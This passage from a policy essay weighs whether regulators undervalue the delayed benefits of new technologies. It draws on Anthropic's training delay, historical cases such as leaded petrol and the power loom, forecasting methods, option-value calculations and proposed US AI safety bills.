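Anthropic's delay could do harm if a less careful competitor moved ahead. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Bostrom thinks one of the less dangerous kinds of pause is for a leader to use some of its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. But he would rather pause after a powerful system exists, when researchers can test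 it. Anthropic's delay comes before the new model exists, so it mainly gives time for security and for research on older models.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue for slowly increasing the number of industries that use a technology, but Anthropic's delay leaves existing models in use. People can still discover harms through those models, as Gans's argument requires. The delay only partly fits Acemoglu and Lensman's account of companies, because Anthropic accepted a private cost to reduce a public risk, while its competitors had no obligation to do the same.

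Amodei opposes a general halt. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing its great benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building it first (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But he wants governments to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

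Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one.

Much of this disagreement is about how fast safety research can advance. A risk that starts at 20% would reach 1% in a little over four years if it fell by half each year, but in about 28 years if it fell by a tenth each year. Many people now alive would die during the longer wait. Researchers have no agreed way to measure the risk, let alone how fast it is falling.

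## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Economists who model catastrophe have to assume most of their numbers, but researchers can compare how older technologies turned out because factories, weavers, telephone companies and regulators left records.

| Technology | Who bore the early cost | Who gained | Lag before the gain | Forecasts of the gain | Could the harm be undone? | How policy erred |
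|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | Owners who rebuilt their plants | Owners, workers and buyers | About 40 years, less near cheap power | Too low in size, too hopeful about speed | Mostly, since the cost was money | Little effect either way |
| Power loom | Hand-loom weavers | Mill owners, and later most workers | None for owners, decades for workers | Too high for workers | No | Too lax, with no help for weavers |
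| Mobile telephone | Almost nobody | Users and phone companies | Short, but the launch came 4 to 10 years late | Far too low | Little harm to undo | Too strict |
| New medicines | Patients injured by unsafe drugs | Patients whom drugs helped | Usually none | Varied by drug | Often not | Too lax on thalidomide in Europe, later too strict for some diseases |
| Nuclear power | People living near accidents | People who breathed less coal smoke | None | Too high for cheap power | Partly | Too strict in closing working reactors |
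| Leaded petrol | Factory workers | Ethyl and motorists | None | Too low for sales | No | Too lax for about 50 years |
| Driverless cars | A few crash victims | People who avoid a crash | None per mile, but decades for a large total | Too early to tell | Not for the victims | Too early to tell |

Most of these technologies helped people as soon as they used them. Only electric motors and the power loom made large groups wait decades to benefit. The owners who rebuilt their factories around motors expected a profit, so they were not the kind of victims the asymmetry claim describes. The power loom is the only close match, because weavers lost their income first and most other workers gained much later.

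A defender of the claim could answer that even a useful product does little good until millions of people have it. This is true of driverless cars, but slow adoption delays many harms too. Leaded petrol could not affect a whole generation of children until most cars ran on it.

Some forecasts of benefits were too high and others too low, and the same was true of forecasts of harm. Officials treated the harm from leaded petrol as zero, while members of the public expected far more deaths from reactors than occurred. The table gives no evidence that harms are easier to predict than benefits.

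Policy was too strict in some cases and too lax in others, and the influence of organised groups explains the difference better than the visibility of the harm does. Broadcasters held up the mobile telephone, mill owners faced no new limits on their looms, and Ethyl kept its lead additive on sale. Nuclear power is the exception, because electricity companies were also well organised but widespread public fear had more influence. The errors also differed greatly in size. Reducing lead in petrol was estimated to prevent 5,160 deaths in 1986, almost five times the yearly deaths that Jarvis and colleagues attributed to Germany's reactor closures. However, the lead estimate rests on disputed findings about blood pressure.

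### Counting false alarms

The seven cases show that policy does not always err on the side of restriction, but they are too few to show how often it does. They are also unrepresentative, because writers prefer absurd forecasts and scandals to products that a regulator judged correctly or that everyone forgot. A fairer test would select many cases by a fixed rule, whatever their outcome.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature for cases that somebody had described as needless regulation and found 88. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met this definition.

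*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, explains why the other 84 failed. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests. For another third, the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were scares on which no regulator had acted, such as the supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism, or cases where critics had looked at only one of several risks.

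Only two of the four confirmed false alarms involved restrictions on a product. In 1977 American regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in humans. The FDA also held back food irradiation, which kills germs, after animal studies that later reviews did not support. In the other two cases the government did more than was needed. In 1976 it vaccinated 40 million Americans against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some of them died as a result. In 1971 it had farmers plant more maize because it expected a crop disease to destroy much of the harvest.

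The definition makes a false alarm hard to confirm, because every unsettled case counts as something else. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that the reviewers labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. There are about 30 real risks and four false alarms among the settled cases, so roughly one settled case in eight is a false alarm. If Cox is right, some of the 30 would move to the unsettled group, and the share of false alarms would be higher.

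Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. They counted complaints, so they cannot say what share of all precautionary rules were mistakes. They also left out rules that were too strict about a real risk. Germany's reactor closures would not count as a false alarm, because reactors can have accidents, however much coal smoke the closures caused. A drug regulator's demand for an unnecessary second trial would not count either. Regulators seem to act on imaginary hazards fairly rarely, but they may still overreact to real ones.

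### What regulators expect their rules to cost

An official who overestimates what a rule will cost is likely to regulate too little. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, looked for pollution and workplace safety rules that had both an official estimate made beforehand and a detailed study made afterwards. They found 25 such rules, mostly American, and called an estimate accurate if the outcome was within its stated margin of error or within 25% of the estimate.

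| What the agency estimated | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the rule | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Agencies overestimated total cost far more often than they underestimated it. But they also tended to overestimate how much pollution a rule would remove, so some rules cost less than estimated because companies did not fully comply. The cost per unit of pollution removed is a better guide. On that measure, the two federal agencies in the sample made six overestimates and six underestimates, and the other six overestimates came from state and foreign agencies.

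Regulators most clearly overestimated the cost of rules that used prices, such as tradable pollution permits. Their estimates were too high for seven out of eight of these rules. Early industry estimates for cutting sulphur dioxide from American power stations ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s permits sold for about $150. Smoke-cleaning equipment removed about 95% of the gas instead of the expected 80 to 85%, and some boilers could burn much more low-sulphur coal than engineers had thought.

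These results count against the policy part of the asymmetry claim, but only for direct costs. Agencies usually left out the inventions a rule might discourage, which are the losses that concerned Romer and Hausman. The sample also depends on which rules someone had chosen to study. Harrington and colleagues disclosed that the US Environmental Protection Agency had paid for part of the work and that Morgenstern was on leave from the agency.

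Resources for the Future later reviewed agencies' estimates of benefits. According to a Cato Institute article, agencies had overestimated the benefits of 10 of 22 rules by at least 25%, underestimated those of six and got the other six about right. Agencies have therefore tended to exaggerate both the costs and the benefits of rules, and the two errors partly cancel out.

### Large public projects

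The largest collection of forecasts is for public works. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public investments, including railways, roads and dams. On average, construction cost 43% more than forecast, and first-year use, a proxy for benefits, was 17% lower than forecast. With these average errors, a project expected to cost $100 million and bring $150 million in benefits would cost $143 million and bring about $125 million, turning an expected gain into a loss.

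The asymmetry claim predicts the opposite pattern. Planners exaggerated the benefits, and their average error was larger for costs than for benefits. Governments also probably share figures more readily for projects that went well, in which case the true errors are larger.

Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, objects that a project can be worth building even if its forecast was wrong. If planners had expected benefits of $200 million, the same errors would still leave a gain of $23 million. He simulated 1,000 versions of the average project, and 87.5% were worth building. But he assumed that planners expected the first year's benefits to equal between 10% and 50% of the construction cost. At the middle of that range, with a 7% discount rate and a 25-year life, the expected benefits would be worth about 3.5 times the cost. Välilä, who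 works at the European Investment Bank, accepts that large, long-lived projects may fall below his range. His simulation therefore shows only that most projects could have been worthwhile.

Railways are also a poor model for new technology. Their passengers mostly travel for reasons planners already know, while the value of electric motors and mobile phones came largely from uses that developed later. Mobile phone companies forecast use fairly well only for the first year.

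### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that such overruns often do no harm. *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) begins with a mill in what was then East Pakistan that made paper from the bamboo in nearby forests. The bamboo flowered and died soon after the mill opened, and the managers had to find other supplies. The planners had foreseen neither the problem nor the managers' solution, and they might never have built the mill if they had foreseen only the problem. Hirschman thought people typically underestimate a project's difficulties and their own ingenuity by similar amounts, so their ignorance leads them to start projects that turn out well.

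If he is right that unexpected gains usually follow unexpected costs, part of the asymmetry claim still holds, and early trouble with a technology is a poor reason to stop it.

Bent Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested Hirschman's idea on the same collection of projects. They reasoned that if he was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecast by more than costs do. They had both figures for 327 projects, and this was true of only 22% of them. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark was one, with costs 45% over the forecast and benefits 90% over. Average benefits fell short of the forecast for all eight types of project, and the shortfalls grew over time, so planners do not seem to have learned from experience.

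Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, called this a test of a straw man. He surveyed the supervisors of 161 World Bank projects and found Hirschman's pattern four times as often as its opposite. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replied that the supervisors had rated projects from memory on a seven-point scale, and that Ika had counted four of the seven points as success, so random answers would have produced more successes than failures. The opposite pattern made up only 3% of Ika's sample, which implies about 12% for Hirschman's, so the hiding hand was not typical even on Ika's figures.

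Critics also argued that first-year use misses a project's wider economic effects. Flyvbjerg cites a review of transport projects in which such effects, where they existed, usually added 10 to 20% to the benefits. In the example with $125 million of benefits, an extra 20% would bring them to $150 million, just enough to cover the cost. Wider effects could therefore let some projects break even, but not those that began with a thinner margin. These effects could be much larger for a general-purpose technology, but nobody has collected forecasts for enough such technologies to check.

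Hirschman's idea fits regulation better. Power companies that had to cut sulphur dioxide found cheaper methods than anyone had planned for. This is evidence against the asymmetry claim, because ingenuity lowered the cost of complying with a restriction.

### Features that predict which side comes late

The seven technologies suggest some features to look for in a new one, but the same cases cannot be used to test those features.

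| Feature | What it delays | Case | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users must reorganise their work first | Benefits | Electric motors | Yes, in most companies |
| The main uses appear only once it is cheap | Benefits | Mobile telephone | Probably |
| Nobody can charge for the benefit | Recognition of benefits | Cleaner air from reactors | Yes, for published proofs |
| Small amounts of damage add up | Harms | Leaded petrol | Possibly, if pupils learn less |
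| The harm resembles common problems | Recognition of harms | Leaded petrol | Yes, for lost entry-level jobs |
| Almost everybody is exposed | Recognition of harms | Leaded petrol | Increasingly |
| Makers control the evidence | Recognition of harms | Leaded petrol | Partly, since they hold the usage records |

AI has features from both groups, so the timing part of the asymmetry claim can't be true or false for AI as a whole. A manufacturer that adopts AI resembles a factory owner in 1905, because the costs come now and the gains follow a reorganisation. A pupil who uses a chatbot for homework is closer to a motorist buying leaded petrol. The help is immediate, while any loss of skill would take years to appear and would be hard to measure once few pupils worked without AI. Cyberattacks, by contrast, do their damage at once, and the victims usually notice.

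A policy that suits one of these uses could therefore be wrong for another. Strict early rules on business software could delay gains that are already slow to arrive, whereas schools need studies that begin while some pupils still do not use AI.

None of the seven technologies could have killed everybody. Most of the policy errors in the table lasted for years before somebody corrected them. These corrections are good evidence about harms that people survive, but nobody could correct an error that caused extinction.

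## Ways to correct the bias

A good correction would give late and scattered effects their full weight, whether they are gains or harms, and would make mistakes easier to reverse. Just making regulators more permissive would have brought mobile phones to market sooner, but it would also have kept lead in petrol even longer.

### Forecasting costs from past costs

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making a product falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. If the current cost is *C* and total production grows *k*-fold, the new cost is *C* × *k*^(−*b*), where *b* measures how fast makers learn. Economists call this relationship an experience curve.

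*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied such curves to solar power, wind, batteries and the machines that make hydrogen. Solar output has grown by 44% a year for 30 years, doubling about every 1.9 years, while costs have fallen by roughly 10% a year. That implies that costs fall by about 18% per doubling, or a *b* of 0.29. With the same *b*, growth of only 10% a year would cut costs by less than 3% a year, so anyone who expects slow growth will also expect high prices.

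Modellers whose work informs international climate policy were far too pessimistic about the cost of solar systems. Nine teams produced 2,905 projections of how fast it would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020. Even the fastest projected fall would have left it at $54 or more, but it cost about $20.

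Many of these modellers also used experience curves, but they set a minimum cost and capped how fast companies could build, to keep their models from predicting an implausibly fast switch to solar power. Way and colleagues found no evidence for such minimums, and real prices have repeatedly fallen below them.

Way and colleagues trust experience curves because researchers have tested them on past data. The researchers picked a date, used only earlier data to forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Across about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted, so users know how far to trust it. But Way and colleagues' own tests on energy technologies used the amount that companies went on to produce, so they show how a given amount of production affects cost but not how much companies will produce.

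The method also fails for most technologies, because their costs hardly change. Adjusted for inflation, oil, coal and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago. Nuclear power became more expensive, and Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) notes that American forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three for decades. Expert forecasts have therefore been wrong in both directions, since those for solar power were too pessimistic. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) adds that any such formula is likely to fail when the technology changes substantially.

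An experience curve could help forecast the price of computing power, and perhaps of having AI complete a task. It can't predict what people will do with cheap AI, which is the source of most of the uncertainty about benefits. Regulators could also use experience curves to estimate what a rule will cost companies, since they have often overestimated that cost for rules that work through prices.

### Forecasts that depend on the decision

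Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen under each policy. They think governments have made little use of forecasts partly because a single forecast does not show officials what a rule would change. Language models drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, under human direction.

Suppose forecasters expect AI to add $100 billion to output next year without a licensing rule and $90 billion with it. They put the chance of a cyberattack costing $500 billion at 6% without the rule and 3% with it. The rule costs $10 billion and avoids $15 billion of expected harm, so it is worth having. If they had made conditional forecasts only for the attack, they would have missed the $10 billion cost.

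Forecasts of what will happen if a rule passes can mislead, because governments often pass rules when danger is already high. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 2% in calm times and 10% in dangerous times, and that a rule halves it. If legislators pass the rule only in dangerous times, the chance is 5% with the rule and 2% without it, so the rule seems to raise the risk. Forecasters have to compare the risk with and without the rule in the same conditions. Agencies could sometimes test a rule's effect directly, for example by choosing at random which products get an extra review.

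Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues point out that Gordon Moore's observation about the number of transistors on a chip became a target that chip makers planned around. A pessimistic forecast of AI's benefits could reduce investment and so come true.

### Scoring both kinds of forecast

Companies that promise cures and campaigners who predict disasters rarely have to account for their errors. One way to score their forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event did not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81, and one who gave it 60% scores 0.36.

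An agency could ask the same people paired questions with the same deadline. For AI and computer security, it might ask how many serious break-ins attackers will carry out with AI by 2028, and how many serious flaws defenders will fix with it by then.

A forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015 showed that regular scoring can identify people and methods that forecast much better than the rest. Sarma and colleagues also describe an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of AI test results from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress. But more capable AI can do more good and more harm, so this error does not show whether people underestimate its benefits or its harms.

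Scoring forecasts has its own bias, because it works sooner for early effects, such as next year's accidents, than for late ones, such as medical gains in 2050. Sarma and colleagues suggest forecasting milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, which for AI in medicine could include the number of drug candidates that enter trials. This helps only if the milestones lead to the final benefit, and a forecaster who does well on short-term questions may do badly on long-term ones.

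### Putting a price on delay

Officials could publish the cost of delay next to the harm they expect a review to prevent. Suppose an AI tool that reads medical scans would bring $40 million in benefits a month, and a safety review takes three months. The tool has a 5% chance of a fault that would do $1 billion of harm, and the review has a 60% chance of finding it. The delay costs $120 million and avoids $30 million of expected harm (0.05 × 0.6 × $1 billion). The review would be worthwhile if it took less than about three weeks, or if the fault would do more than $4 billion of harm.

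The FDA's 2026 draft guidance on drug trials moves in this direction, but without numbers.

Sarma and colleagues explain why people tend to overlook the costs of precaution. If a government fails to prepare for dangerous AI, people will see the harm and know whom to blame. The costs of too much precaution are "often diffuse and delayed", and include rules that only large companies can afford to follow, limits on AI that defends computer systems, and research that nobody starts. Their explanation is very close to the asymmetry claim. They also warn that the opposite argument, that being unprepared is worse than being overprepared, can be used to justify almost any amount of spending on precaution.

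The main weakness of such a calculation is that the company usually supplies the estimate of lost benefits. Planners of public works have overestimated how much the works would be used even with no product to sell, and a company has a stronger motive to overestimate. Officials could adjust each new estimate by the average past error, so that if earlier applicants had promised twice what they delivered, the $40 million would become $20 million. After this correction, the review in the example would still cost more than it saved, and the calculation would still leave out inventions that nobody attempts.

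### What a year of waiting is worth

Delay can be worth its drawbacks if useful information arrives in the meantime. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wilderness land. They showed that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more will build too readily, because building gives up the option of deciding later.

Suppose a technology has a 70% chance of producing a benefit of 100 and a 30% chance of causing a harm of 200. Delaying it by a year reduces the benefit or harm by a tenth.

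| Choice | If beneficial (70%) | If harmful (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch fully now | +100 | −200 | 10 |
| Wait a year, and waiting reveals which it is | +90 | 0 | 63 |
| Wait a year, but only use can reveal which it is | +90 | −180 | 9 |
| Run a trial at one-tenth scale for a year | +91 | −20 | about 58 |

Waiting is worth 63 if it reveals whether the technology is harmful, because the regulator can then block it in the 30% of cases where it is. If nobody learns anything by waiting, the regulator faces the same gamble a year later, with the possible gains and losses a tenth smaller.

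If the technology is beneficial, the trial yields a tenth of the first year's gain, which is 1, followed by the remaining 90. If the technology is harmful, the trial does a tenth of the full harm, which is 20, before it ends. The expected value is 0.7 × 91 − 0.3 × 20, or 57.7.

Even an imperfect review can be worthwhile. A one-year review that caught only half of the harmful technologies and wrongly blocked 30% of the beneficial ones would still be worth about 17, which is more than launching at once. But if a perfect answer takes five years instead of one, the value of waiting falls from 63 to 41, and beyond about 19 years it would be better to launch at once. Neither a trial nor a year's wait is worthwhile if the technology has more than about a 95% chance of being beneficial.

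For AI, waiting makes sense when laboratory tests can find the danger, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, while a trial makes sense for effects that appear only in use, such as those on jobs or pupils' skills.

A trial also needs somebody who can stop the technology if the result is bad. Otherwise the trial is worth less than the 10 from launching at once, because it only postpones the same outcome. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to build the capacity to regulate AI now but avoid heavy rules until they know more. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, testing before release and legal definitions that regulators can update quickly. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but place a negligible burden on companies.

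That may be optimistic, since even reporting rules take staff time, and a regulator with more powers may use them too often. Winter and Bullock also argue that the stakes justify almost anything that improves the odds even slightly. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning can justify unlimited precaution.

### Permission that grows, expires or changes

A regulator can allow limited use and expand it as evidence arrives. California did this in reverse with Waymo. For AI, a regulator might let a company offer a new model to a few hundred security firms before selling it to everyone, or let an AI system suggest medical treatments before it can order them.

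Sarma and colleagues recommend basing different policies on different evidence. Safety and security rules should respond to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Jobs policies can respond to effects that economists observe, such as lay-offs and falling wages. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts, since starting and stopping it is expensive.

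They also want certain events, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, to make officials reconsider their plans. But they advise against automatic responses, because AI has already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable and policy hardly changed. Officials can easily ignore a trigger that has no consequences, so one compromise would be to require the regulator to publish a decision with its reasons within a fixed time, without dictating what it decides.

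An expiry date ends a rule unless legislators renew it, so supporters have to show that it is still useful. The 1992 law that let the FDA charge fees for faster reviews was due to expire after five years. Congress has renewed it every five years since, revising the agency's review targets each time. However, an organised industry that can't get a rule repealed may find it easier to block a renewal. For example, an expiry date on the limits to lead in petrol would have given Ethyl, which sold the lead additive, another chance to end them.

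Legislators can also put an expiry date on a limit on regulation. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. A company could plan around such a date, for example by training a risky model before the states regained their powers.

Later review lets policymakers change a rule without ending it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers update the thresholds that decide which models a law covers, and replace the measure behind them if it stops working. A threshold for computing power, for example, would become useless if small models became dangerous. The report also recommends a system for reporting harm after a model's release, similar to the one doctors use to report harm from drugs.

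Reports of harm can show that a regulator was wrong to approve a tool, but not that it was wrong to reject one. A review that relies on such reports would repeat the bias it is meant to correct, so the regulator should also collect evidence of benefits, such as time saved or illnesses caught early. It could compare places that adopted a tool with similar places that did not.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how far AI systems can develop new AI models by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Monitoring costs little if the danger never appears, but it helps only if officials act on what they learn.

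### Paying the people who lose first

Payments to early losers would let a technology spread without leaving a few people to bear the cost, and could weaken the pressure to block it. As the hand-loom weavers' case shows, payments should go only to people already in the trade, or they will attract newcomers.

*AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues from the history of American telephone operators that governments should allow technologies that replace workers but reduce the harm to existing workers. It favours policies that would be useful whether or not AI disrupts the labour market.

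Wage insurance is one way to do this. Suppose an office worker who earned $60,000 loses her job to AI and finds another at $45,000. If the scheme pays half of the difference for two years, she receives $15,000 in total. The scheme gives her a reason to take a new job quickly, and it pays only for an actual loss.

AI may hurt different people than automating telephone exchanges did. The Federal Reserve's staff review found signs of harm to workers early in their careers. A graduate who was never hired can't point to a job she lost, so a scheme for existing workers would miss her. The draft Great American AI Act would make companies disclose mass lay-offs related to AI, but those disclosures would also leave out people the companies never hired.

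Sarma and colleagues accept that job losses could come too suddenly for policies that wait for evidence. They advise governments to set up payment systems and training places in advance, because the necessary laws and administration take years to put in place. No country could quickly arrange compensation for losses as large as those in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

### Bills before the US Congress

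In December 2026 three American bills would have given a new regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous AI models. None would have overridden stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor or sponsors | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
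| Condition for release | The regulator's approval | No binding federal safety standards | Government safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | Yes, if CAISI requires them |

The MONITOR Act resembles American drug law since 1962 because a company must wait for approval. An official can delay a model by doing nothing, and has the same fear of blame as a drug regulator. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the 1938 law, which let a company go ahead unless the government objected. That makes false rejections less likely but false approvals more likely.

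The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Its sponsors describe it as "built to adapt" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, while the power to issue emergency stop orders would begin almost immediately. The government could therefore stop a model well before routine tests were in place to help it decide when to do so.

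Hashim and colleagues describe no provision that would make the regulator publish the benefits lost while it decides. Such a requirement would be simple to add. A regulator could report how long each review took, what users were waiting for, and how often a review found a serious problem.

Other proposals from the same year vary widely. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Unlike approval before release, this delays nothing until a danger appears. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies, and would have overridden state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules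 were in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). His pause has no fixed end date, so it could last as long as Congress failed to agree on the rules.

### Sudden harm and unknown benefits

Staged permission fails if a small trial can do the full harm. In the option-value example, a trial that did the full harm of 200 would be worth only 3.7, less than launching at once, because it would delay the gain without reducing the loss. A trial there is better than a full launch only if it does less than about 90% of the full harm. A faulty hiring tool tried by one company would do much less than that, but a model that could help somebody start a pandemic might not, because a single user could be enough to cause the full harm.

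Evidence about such dangers has to come from tests before release, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, or from the formal models of AI risk. But a company must build a dangerous AI model before anyone can test it, and a thief could steal it before the tests are done. Passing a test also shows only that the testers did not find the danger. If the possible harm were extinction and no test could be trusted, the only choice left would be whether to build the AI model at all.

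The opposite objection is that regulators can't know what they are blocking. *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* notes that Theodore Maiman, who invented the laser, called it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964, and lasers now read bar codes and carry telephone calls. To judge whether an AI tool would destroy more jobs than it created, an official would have to predict how workers would use it, how much it would raise output, and which later inventions would depend on it. The largest companies know the most about AI, so they could also shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out.

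The difficulty of foreseeing uses is a strong argument against officials choosing which useful applications AI companies should develop. It is a much weaker argument against a rule aimed at a specific danger, because an official can stop a model from helping people make pathogens without foreseeing every use of AI. The laser is also an example chosen after it had succeeded, and inventors can fail to foresee harms as well as uses. Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, did not foresee what it would do to children.

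If officials don't know what a restriction is blocking, they should keep it narrow and give it an expiry date. They could also exempt research, so that people can discover uses nobody predicted. Automatic expiry would be too risky for a danger that could not be reversed. A scheduled review would be safer, with the rule staying in force until officials decide otherwise.
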